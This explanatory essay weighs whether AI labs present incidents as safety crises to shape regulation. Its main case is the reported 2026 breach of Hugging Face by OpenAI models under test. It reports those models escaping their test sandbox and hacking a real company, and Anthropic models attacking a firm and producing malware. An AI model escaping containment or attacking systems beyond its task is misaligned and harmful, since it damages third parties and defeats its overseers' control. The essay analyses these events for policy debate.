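# Do AI Companies Present Incidents as Safety Crises to Shape Regulation? How to Judge the Competing Explanations

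## The dispute and what would count as an answer

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, described several cases of damage done by their AI systems as warnings about AI in general. Critics answered that the companies were frightening legislators into writing rules that suit large companies.

The most debated case began on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and concluded that safety must keep pace with fast-growing capabilities. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the event as a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

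The developer's account has been defended as a warning, but others have read it as an excuse, an advertisement or a bid for favourable rules. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety-testing firm Apollo Research, took it as a warning. He told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that nobody had intended the attack, that it did real harm, and that more powerful systems were coming soon. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, took it as an excuse, objecting in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that talk of a model "going rogue" moves the blame from the company to the model. That worry had grown by November, when a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*,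 warned that investigators who study the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions may end up building the company's defence for it.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) described OpenAI's disclosure as an advertisement. A company that says its product hacked a real firm by accident is also saying how good the product is. Klonick pointed out that OpenAI then enrolled the victim in its own programme for cyber defenders.

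Critics suspected AI companies of using safety fears to shape regulation even before the incident. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to stoke fear and win rules that would hurt open models.

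### The terms

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm, broke into something or escaped its limits, or in which someone used it to do so. A worrying test score is not an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, similarly separates incidents from hazards in its online monitor. The monitor's machine-written entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, classifies the July event as an incident because harm had happened.

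*Crisis framing* means describing an incident as a sign of a wider danger from AI, instead of as one company's fault or a routine failure. The security specialist Dan Guido, whom Klonick quotes, called the same event "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", which blames one company. A single document can contain both kinds of description. In August, OpenAI wrote that agents with comparable abilities would soon be widely available, and a few paragraphs away it admitted that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Crisis framing is therefore a matter of degree, and calling a description crisis framing does not imply that it is wrong.

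*Regulatory capture* occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. Some scholars define it more loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that definition, a good safety law would count as capture if a lab had helped to shape it, so the charge would be easy to prove but not very damning. The narrower definition is the one worth arguing about because it requires that the public lose something. It does not require bribery, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the process "need not be a corrupt one". Legislators who know little about a technology ask people who know more, and those people often work for the companies in question.

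A *regulatory moat* is a rule that protects established companies because rivals find it harder or more expensive to meet. Moats and capture overlap but are not the same. Drug licensing keeps small firms out of the market, but many people think the public still benefits overall. If they are right, the rule is a moat but not capture.

The rivals in this dispute are often the makers of *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run because their weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, are public. Five days before OpenAI's disclosure, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one called Kimi K3, which even sceptics rated about level with the best publicly available models of early 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Safety advocates worry about such models because users can sometimes remove the guardrails and nobody can recall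 the copies once they are on the internet, as Perrigo explains in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their weights private, so they would gain from closer scrutiny of open-weight models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed the day after the disclosure. That interest is a large part of why the accusation of moat-building sounds plausible to people who have seen no direct evidence for it.

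### Four questions that people run together

- Is the danger real?
- Is the company's statement accurate?
- Why did the company make the statement?
- Who benefits from it?

In much of the dispute, people answer one of these questions and believe they have answered another. OpenAI's July disclosure shows how much the answers can differ. The danger was real at least to the extent that Hugging Face had found the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone knew whose models were responsible. But the accuracy of OpenAI's statement was open to challenge. OpenAI wrote that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment", and the security researcher Jake Williams told Kahn and Forlini that this was either a cop-out or marketing.

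The incident benefited advocates of open models, who were among the first to make use of it. Within a week, Perrigo reports, dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence, and Nvidia cited the incident as proof that defenders need models they can run themselves. Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese open-weight model during the attack, after a closed one refused to help. But who benefited doesn't show why OpenAI published its confession, since nobody thinks it did so to help Nvidia's campaign. Why OpenAI chose its wording is a separate question, and the answers to the other questions don't settle it.

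Some critics assume that if an incident helps an AI company, the company must have made it up. The columnist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, encountered many readers who called the attack a marketing stunt. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, he called that ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models for days and law enforcement was involved, though he allowed that the company might gain from presenting a security failure as proof of capability. In a post reproduced in Weiß (2026), *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt*, the AI safety communicator Robert Miles complained that some people will believe almost anything if it sounds cynical enough.

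People mock the opposite inference less, from "the danger is real" to "the company is being straight with us", but it is no better. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the labs, made neither inference when he spoke to Brangham and Norris of PBS in August. He found the event alarming, and he also said that OpenAI "really screwed up" by neglecting basic isolation and monitoring. Klonick likewise accepts that the breach happened but rejects the story OpenAI told about it.

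### Three explanations, and why a company can fit all of them

There are three main candidate explanations for why labs use crisis framing. The *moat explanation* is that they use it to obtain rules that protect them from competitors. The *ordinary-reaction explanation* is that it comes from alarm, sincere belief and the usual ways people and firms respond to trouble. The *commercial explanation* is that it helps with sales, investors or reputation, whether or not labs also want to influence regulation. This last explanation covers both the excuse and the advertisement.

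These explanations can all be partly true of one company, because the people in it have different motives. Its engineers may be frightened while its lawyers worry about liability, its lobbyists want a bill passed, and its chief executive is thinking about the share price, the end of the world, or both. A public statement usually passes through several of these people. Inside OpenAI, for example, there were at least two views of the risk before the Hugging Face incident. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told top executives months earlier that the newest models were not being properly monitored during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time.

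A person can also be both sincere and self-interested. People easily believe things that are good for their employer, and a chief executive who sincerely thinks that only careful, well-funded labs should build powerful AI will ask for much the same rules as one who merely wants less competition. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much each motive contributed to a particular statement than to look for a single true motive.

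### Diagnostic evidence

*Diagnostic evidence* is evidence that is more likely under one explanation than under another. Most of the evidence the two sides cite against each other is not diagnostic.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a slower pace of AI development, and his head of public policy, Sarah Heck, followed it with requests to the government. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that she asked for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and allow the government to block unsafe ones. Lab leaders who sincerely fear what they are building would ask for a testing law, but so would leaders who want to burden their rivals with paperwork. An observer can therefore learn almost nothing about a lab's motives from the request. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya nevertheless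 read Amodei's essay as a case for concentrating power with Anthropic, while sympathisers read it as candour, and both readings mostly reflected what each side already believed.

The details of a request can be better evidence. A lab looks more like the schemer if it asks for a rule that exempts it, and less like the schemer if the rule's main burden would fall on its own products. A *costly act* can also help. This is an action that would lose a company money, time or position, so the company would be unlikely to take it unless it meant what it said. Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, whether or not other labs did the same. The strength of this evidence depends on how much Anthropic would really lose by doing so, which is not obvious.

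Kahn, Forlini and Klonick all noticed that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face called for more regulation in July. Anyone who counts a call for rules as evidence of moat-building has to count this silence as evidence against it. The silence should weigh about as much as the theory led them to expect a call. No evidence could count against a theory on which the labs are scheming both when they ask for rules and when they don't.

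The silence is still weak evidence. Two members of Congress unveiled an AI Kill Switch Act the day after the disclosure, although OpenAI had not called for new rules in its text, and a company that wanted them could reasonably have guessed that it didn't need to ask. A private message in which an executive said so would be much stronger evidence, because an innocent company would be unlikely to produce one.

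### The events, and the order of the checks

Five events from late 2025 to the end of 2026 supply most of the evidence.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports a cyber-espionage campaign that used AI with little human oversight; a US senator calls for tougher regulation. | The Decoder |
| April 2026 | Anthropic unveils Mythos, a model whose hacking skills alarm security officials and financial regulators. | Kahn and Forlini |
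| July 2026 | OpenAI models under test break into Hugging Face. | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower AI development, citing the Hugging Face incident; OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agrees. | Berkowitz |
| December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI say that their unreleased models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and that the public faces no immediate threat. | Anthropic (2026) |

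Only the November and July events are incidents in the strict sense. The April event is a product launch, the September one a persuasion campaign, and the December one a research finding. All five events belong together because in each case a lab had to decide how frightening to sound.

The December statement matters because the labs chose to sound calm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the two labs and the Trump administration coordinating to ease fears about encryption after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. If we collected only alarms, we would see labs raising alarms whatever their motives were, so the collection could not help us identify those motives.

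The order in which one checks the explanations matters. It helps to write down what each one predicts before looking at the evidence, so that the evidence doesn't influence the predictions. The next step is to compare the company's account with what outside investigators found, because checking its accuracy requires no theory of anyone's motives. After that, one can look across events at which ones the labs called crises, what they then asked governments for, who would pay for the rules they requested, and what the companies gave up themselves. Lobbying records, financial filings and private messages come later. They can be the most diagnostic evidence, but few of them are public, and it is easy to read too much into a leaked email without the other evidence. Weighing the findings comes last, because two that look independent may rest on the same press release.

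## The regulatory-moat explanation: how a scare could protect large companies

The regulatory-moat explanation predates the incidents it is now applied to. Its supporters usually state it in a sentence or two, on social media or a podcast, without saying how a scare would lead to protection for large companies. Economists worked out most of that mechanism decades ago, for railways, coal mines and bootleg whiskey. We can use their work to supply the missing steps and see what else supporters must accept if they accept the explanation.

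### Who makes the accusation, and what they stand to gain

LeCun has made this argument the longest. In a post of 29 October 2023, which DailyAI reproduced, he named Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the people "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He criticized his fellow scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio less harshly, saying they were only giving the lobbyists ammunition. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. The company relied on open models, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* pointed out, so a rule against them would have hurt it.

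When he attacked Anthropic over its cyberattack report in November 2025, he was about to leave Meta, according to The Decoder. At VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, he said in 2026 that companies like Anthropic are "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports. His interests have changed since he attacked the report, but they still conflict with Anthropic's. He now has his own company, which is betting that the next advance will not come from the large language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. He also promotes Project Tapestry, an effort to train a shared open model. In a United Nations speech transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he listed IBM, Nvidia, AMD and Intel among the project's participants.

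LeCun isn't consistent about the labs' motives. When he accuses them of lobbying to outlaw a competitor, he implies that they are acting out of calculation. But at VivaTech he also called people who expect language models to reach superintelligence "hypnotized", and in both 2023 and 2026 he complained of a "superiority complex" among those who think only they can handle AI. These descriptions suggest people who believe what they are saying, which fits the ordinary-reaction explanation better.

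The best-known version of the charge came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. On 14 October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He was answering Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had just published a speech in his newsletter.

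In that speech (*Import AI 431*), Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds that the creatures are real. He said he was "deeply afraid". Near the end, he argued that larger policy changes become possible once the public joins a debate that elites have been having among themselves, because "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He added that there would "surely be some crisis" and that people should have policy ideas ready for it. A month later, Anthropic published its cyberattack report, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation.

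Clark plainly understood how a crisis moves legislators, so a suspicious reader could easily connect those events. But sincere campaigners also prepare for the next disaster, and Clark urged the public to demand disclosure from the labs themselves: economic data, monitoring for harm to children, and details of misaligned systems. He didn't mention competitors, though someone planning to use a crisis to shut out rivals would have had good reason not to say so in a newsletter.

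Sacks had interests of his own. Venture capitalists like him make money from start-ups, and the administration he worked for was trying to stop states from regulating AI. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas.

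A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that hurting start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

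The exemption answers Sacks's complaint about start-ups well, but it does little to answer LeCun's complaint about open models, because a company like Meta earns far more than $500 million. The point about customers is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic loses a sale when a start-up builds its product on a free open-weight model instead of on Anthropic's model, Claude.

The argument resurfaced in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and that Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. In a post answering Baker, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He said he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular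 risks. This falls well short of making those models illegal, though such rules could still restrict them heavily. Sacks later warned that a regulator would make AI models wait for approval, as drivers do at an American motor-vehicle office.

*Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026) describes a September investigation in which the *New York Post*, citing industry insiders, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of overselling "rogue AI" incidents to press the administration into rules that would keep out future competitors. Hussain thinks the timing suggests a planned publicity campaign. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that one of its models had attacked a real company after mistaking it for part of a test, and that another had produced malicious software that ended up in a public code library.

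This is weak evidence of a campaign. The victim, Hugging Face, spoke first, and it had no reason to help two closed labs build a regulatory moat. A simpler explanation for the cluster is that OpenAI's admission led other companies to check their own logs, or made it harder for them to keep quiet. Hussain also cites Abhi Kumar, co-founder of the company Voice AI, who said the Hugging Face incident looked like a badly secured test. He may well be right, but that would explain the break-in rather than the publicity. The *Post*'s owner, News Corp, has licensed its newspapers' content to OpenAI since 2024, which, if anything, gives it a commercial reason to go easy on OpenAI.

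On CBS, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed the "doomsday narratives" as theatrics, Hussain reports. He was disputing the danger more than alleging a regulatory moat. He had come closer to alleging one in June 2025, when he told reporters that Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains AI, so a slowdown would reduce its orders. It also agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main distributor of open models, for $12.9 billion, according to TheWrap.

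By June 2026 the accusation had spread widely through the industry and the administration, as The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) observed. It appeals to people with little else in common. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also invests in AI start-ups, said in 2023 that large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open source, as LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reported. Vice President JD Vance hinted at the same thing in February 2025. Stoller's *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) comes from another political direction. Stoller campaigns against monopolies and has no AI company to protect. He doesn't object to regulation itself, but worries that the people who build AI will decide how the government controls them.

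LeCun would lose from the rules he opposes, and Amodei might gain from them. Either could still be right, LeCun about Anthropic and Amodei about the danger. But anyone who discounts the labs' warnings because of the labs' interests should discount Nvidia's reassurances for the same reason.

### What economists say about companies that want rules

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the starting point for most later work on regulatory capture, George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Governments can compel people and companies can't, so companies want governments to give them subsidies, keep out new competitors, suppress substitute products and fix prices. For a lab that sells access to a closed model, open-weight models are a substitute product. Companies often get the rules they want because a few producers each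 gain a lot from a favourable rule, while millions of consumers each lose too little to organise against it.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He found looser limits where farmers used more trucks and where trucks threatened railways less. His theory doesn't require a scare. A test like this can show that rules follow the interests of affected groups, but not whether anyone frightened the public to get those rules.

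His theory leaves a puzzle, which is why a company would want a rule that costs it money. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained that it can still profit if the rule costs its rivals more. Let Δc be the extra cost to the company of each unit it sells, and Δp the rise in the market price once its rivals pass on some of their own extra costs. On existing sales of q units, the company's profit changes by about

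q × (Δp − Δc).

Suppose a testing rule adds $1 to a lab's cost per unit and $4 to its rivals'. If the rivals raise their prices by $3 and the lab matches them without losing sales, it earns $2 more per unit than before. But if the rule exempts the rivals, their prices don't change and the lab earns $1 less per unit. Raising rivals' costs can work without bankrupting them, and it pays immediately, unlike selling at a loss to drive them out.

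This arithmetic doesn't fit open-weight models well because they are free to download. A rule would hurt their makers more by making it risky or illegal to release a model at all than by raising their prices.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why such rules attract respectable support, using the example of laws that ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a reason they can state publicly. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they profit when the legal shops are shut. The two groups don't need to coordinate.

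The venture-capital firm a16z published an essay that applied this to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and company bosses as the bootleggers. But the essay defines bootleggers so broadly that nearly everybody qualifies, since it counts people who receive a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" as probable bootleggers. In Yandle's story, bootleggers make money from the rule, so a charity researcher who gets the same salary whether or not the law passes is not one, however alarming her reports are. The essay also barely allows for someone being both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

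Incidents play little part in these theories, so we also need research from political science. In *Crisis exploitation* (2009), Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell studied 15 crises and the arguments that followed over how to describe them. They define crisis exploitation as the deliberate use of crisis rhetoric to change how much support office-holders and policies have. People argue about how bad the event was, whether its causes lay inside or outside the responsible organisation, and what should change. A lab that describes a break-in as a sign of where AI is heading attributes much of the cause to something outside itself, while a critic who blames a badly built test attributes it to the lab.

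Boin and his colleagues wrote about politicians, who exploit crises, often sincerely, to keep their jobs or change policies they dislike. They also found that the political contests that follow a crisis are hard to predict, partly because official inquiries can shape the public account in ways no side controls. A lab that exploits a crisis therefore takes a risk, because it may not know at the outset whether it will be consulted as an expert or blamed.

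### What has to go right for a scare to pay

These theories can be combined into one explanation with five claims: a lab presents an incident as a general danger, officials become alarmed, the lab influences the rule they write, the rule hurts the lab's rivals more than the lab, and the lab foresaw and wanted this outcome. If, for illustration, each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Yet critics often argue for one or two of the claims and assume the others.

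If officials ignored a lab's warning, though, that wouldn't prove the lab had no such motive, because the plan may simply have failed. The better test of motive is whether the lab could reasonably have expected the middle steps to work when it gave the warning. Its earlier experience is useful evidence of what it could have expected.

In this step, the lab *presents the incident as a general danger*. The step fails if the lab mainly blames itself, plays the event down, or only repeats what others are already saying. OpenAI's documents on the Hugging Face incident do some of all three, but also warn the world. The joint statement on cryptography in December 2026 reassured people instead.

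The regulatory-moat explanation depends on officials being frightened by the lab's description, so it fails if they don't react or if they react to something else. Murphy's response in November 2025 suggests that a company report can be enough to alarm a single senator. The White House was harder to persuade. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how, after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, officials who had mocked safety fears began to discuss reviewing new models before release. By then, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products. Officials who can try a model themselves rely less on the company's description of it. Alarm doesn't always produce a law, either. Hussain's newspaper, The Express Tribune, also reported that the Senate had blocked an AI "kill switch" bill.

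*Influencing the rule.* The evidence for the moat explanation is mixed on this step. Anthropic says it helped to shape SB 53, but at the federal level its warnings worked against it. The White House opposed its plan to extend access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, partly on security grounds. In June the government issued an order that Anthropic described as suspending all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn calls the Fable 5 measure a temporary restriction on foreign access. By September the labs were "in full panic" over the public's dislike of AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and the backlash against data centres had shown them how quickly opinion could turn.

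In 2023, an AI lab might have hoped to frighten the US government and then guide its response. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had seen a frightened government restrict Anthropic's products. If the company kept warning of danger after that, proponents of the regulatory-moat explanation have to show why it still expected to benefit.

Whether a rule hurts rivals more than the lab depends on its thresholds and exemptions. A rule can also favour big firms a little without protecting them much. Kahn points out that restaurant chains probably cope with food-safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants.

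The moat, if there is one, protects labs that are near the frontier and keep their weights private, rather than large companies in general. Meta and Nvidia are enormous, and Hussain says their leaders want AI companies to "run as fast as possible". If fear of AI protected all big firms, we would expect Meta and Nvidia to be spreading it.

It is easy to show that the labs foresaw the advantage, because Sacks and LeCun have been explaining it to them in public for years, but much harder to prove that they wanted it. OpenAI has at least admitted to mixed motives in a related matter, its decision to stop sharing its work. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said in 2023 that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He was talking about OpenAI's own secrets, not laws that would apply to others. In May 2023, Altman told lawmakers that OpenAI didn't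 want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, but that they would still have to "comply with things".

### Mattel and the toy-safety law

In August and September 2007 the toymaker Mattel recalled more than 20 million Chinese-made toys. Some had lead paint, but most contained small magnets that could injure children who swallowed them. Many Americans blamed Chinese factories. On 21 September a Mattel executive, Thomas Debrowski, apologised in Beijing and admitted that the great majority of the recalled toys had a flaw in Mattel's own design. Many Americans had therefore seen one company's mistake as a danger from a whole class of products, which is the first step of the sequence, whether or not Mattel intended it.

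The big toymakers had already asked for regulation. Eric Lipton and Louise Story reported in the *New York Times* that month that the industry had taken the unusual step of asking the federal government to make safety testing compulsory. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which Congress passed in August 2008, set strict limits on lead and required third-party laboratories to test products for children aged 12 or under. But it allowed a manufacturer to use its own laboratory if the regulator was satisfied that managers couldn't interfere with the results. In 2009 the regulator approved several of Mattel's laboratories.

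People who made wooden toys at home had no laboratories, and they had to spread the cost of each test over a few dozen toys instead of a few million. They formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to protest, and in 2011 Congress relaxed the requirements for small-batch makers. The case closely resembles what Salop and Scheffman described, because the company whose recalls helped bring about the law was also among those best able to comply with it.

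The evidence about motive is much weaker. It consists of public testimony, lobbying and the outcome, and no known internal Mattel document shows a plan to burden small competitors. Mattel also had another obvious reason to want a government testing rule. It had to persuade parents to buy its toys that Christmas, and the rule would have helped with that even if every small toymaker had been exempt. The law could therefore have protected Mattel from small competitors without anyone at the company intending it.

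### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

Philip Morris fought the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate cigarettes in the 1990s, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency lacked the authority. The company then began to support giving the agency that authority, which Congress did in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009.

Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States at the time. The law restricted advertising, which famous brands need less than obscure ones. It also required a review of new products that brands already on sale in early 2007 could skip. Opponents called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Two big rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, challenged its marketing restrictions in court, but Philip Morris did not join them. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids filled the Baptist role by supporting the law. Judged on outward evidence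 alone, this is a very strong case of moat-building.

Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal papers. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied them for *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005). They found that Philip Morris's support for regulation was part of a wider effort to repair its public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. The company wanted to look legitimate and responsible, and it hoped regulation would improve its position in lawsuits.

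That is mostly the commercial explanation. A critic who looked only at who gained from the law would have inferred that Philip Morris wanted to freeze the market, and would have missed the motives emphasized in the company's own documents. McDaniel and Malone published four years before the law passed, so they could not rule out that holding back rivals became a more important motive during the final negotiations. Even so, the case shows why it is risky to infer a company's motive from the design of a rule.

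The parallel with AI has limits. There was no single tobacco incident, and Philip Morris came to support regulation after decades of denying the harms of cigarettes, whereas some of the dangers AI labs talk about are still to come. But lead paint and cigarettes did harm people, and children would have been better off without lead in their toys even if Mattel and Philip Morris had been as cynical as their worst critics believed.

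### What the moat explanation predicts

Since a request for regulation fits all three explanations, the moat explanation has to predict something that the others don't.

The clearest prediction is about how a lab would respond if a legislator offered to exempt its competitors from a bill while keeping every safety duty for the lab itself. A lab that wants a moat should lose interest in the bill or fight the exemption. A lab that wants to look responsible should be happy to accept it. A lab that sincerely fears AI might also object, but only if the exempted models were dangerous, so the best test is an exemption for weak models that compete on price.

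The rules a company supports are also evidence of whether it wants a moat. Strict liability for damage, for example, would cost the labs a lot and give them little advantage over anyone. Licences or limits on releasing weights would burden their rivals more. If two such rules would make people about equally safe, a company trying to build a moat should consistently prefer the one that burdens its rivals more, even after its own worst incidents.

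If the moat explanation is right, how alarmed labs sound should also depend more on what they could gain than on the harm involved. They should sound most worried about incidents that reflect badly on open-weight models or smaller developers, and when a bill they could influence is under discussion. They should say less about equally serious incidents whose remedy only they would pay for, and sound less worried once it becomes clear that alarm would probably lead to restrictions on their own products.

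Finally, if companies are following this strategy, their private communications should contain evidence of it. People who plan to raise their rivals' costs have to estimate those costs at some point, or at least discuss which companies a threshold would cover. An email that treats harm to open-weight developers as a reason to support a rule would be hard to explain in any other way. Merely asking how the rule would affect those developers would not prove much, since a conscientious policy team would ask that too.

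## The ordinary-reaction explanation: alarm, belief and routine crisis communication

A company can describe its own accident as a warning to the world without any plan to influence the law. Its staff may be frightened, or they may have expected such an accident for years and think it proves them right. They may also leave the statement to a communications department, which writes what companies usually say after accidents. All of these reactions can occur in one company, but they lead to different statements. A defender of the labs who switches between them whenever the evidence doesn't fit is not explaining why the company said what it did.

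### Alarm

After the Hugging Face incident, Altman told the podcaster Patrick O'Shaughnessy that it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". He said OpenAI had paused training, and that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society adapted. The blogger Scott Alexander, who collected these reactions in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), thought an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon seemed "spooked".

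Alexander thought the pause counted against the idea that OpenAI was advertising, because a company wouldn't invent an incident that made it stop training. But he acknowledged that OpenAI might have needed to rearrange its chips anyway, and that Altman might have noticed this was a useful moment to look worried. Altman also didn't say whether the pause covered every model or only the one involved, so it is hard to tell how much training OpenAI gave up.

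Alexander was puzzled that Altman was surprised. People who write about AI risk have long expected a model to break out of a test, and Altman knows their work. In March 2015, nine months before OpenAI launched, he suggested in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, that governments could require the most advanced AI development to happen only on air-gapped computers, which have no network connection.

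Outsiders disagreed about how surprising the event was. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called it "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), believed that an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable tools could have done the same thing in most networks. He wrote that it was "only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes" (sealed-off environments for running untrusted software). If he is right, OpenAI's staff had more reason to worry about their own security than about AI in general.

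Some people at OpenAI can't have been astonished in July. OpenAI wrote in its own report that it saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the test run (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Two employees had also warned executives about poor monitoring. Astonishment is therefore a poor explanation for the July statement, unless the news spread very slowly inside the company. Fear is a better explanation, since people who know that something could happen are often shaken when it does.

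### Belief

People who already think AI is dangerous see an incident as confirmation. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades. Alexander says that when people ask Yudkowsky about events like this one, he answers that he has imagined them too often for them to affect him.

Belief leads to crisis framing more directly than fright does. A frightened engineer may mainly want to know what went wrong with the sandbox, while a believer is more likely to treat that as a detail and see the break-in as a sign of what stronger models will do. Alexander reasons this way. He took the economist Tyler Cowen to be arguing that the modest damage was reassuring, and answered that a mild cough as the first symptom shouldn't reassure a patient with early cancer. The comparison is fair if the break-in is an early sign of something worse, but it won't persuade a reader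 who doubts that.

Sincere people can therefore overstate what an incident shows. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research group, warned others who share his worries against doing this. Many of them were saying the incident proved that current alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make models behave as intended, don't work. Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI hadn't applied those techniques to some of the models involved, in which case the incident couldn't show that the techniques fail. A lab leader who made the same mistake in public would be exaggerating the danger without thinking about competitors.

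### Routine crisis communication

Companies often have accidents, and researchers have studied what they say afterwards. The most influential account is situational crisis communication theory, which W. Timothy Coombs set out in a 2007 article, *Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis*. He began with the psychological finding that people look for someone to hold responsible when something goes wrong. The more responsibility they assign to an organisation, the more its reputation suffers.

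Coombs sorted crises by how much responsibility people usually assign to the organisation. They assign little if the organisation is a victim, for example of an earthquake or of someone who tampers with its products. They assign more for accidents such as technical faults, and the most for crises the organisation could have prevented, such as those caused by human error or misconduct. A history of similar crises or an already bad reputation makes the damage worse.

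In his slides for the Institute for PR (2013), he therefore advises an organisation to tell people first how to protect themselves, then to show sympathy and explain how it will stop the problem recurring, and only then to attend to its reputation. At that point it can deny that there is a crisis or that it is to blame, play down its responsibility or the harm, or rebuild trust through apology and compensation. The more responsible people think it is, the more it should lean towards apology. It shouldn't mix denial with the other responses, because they undermine each other.

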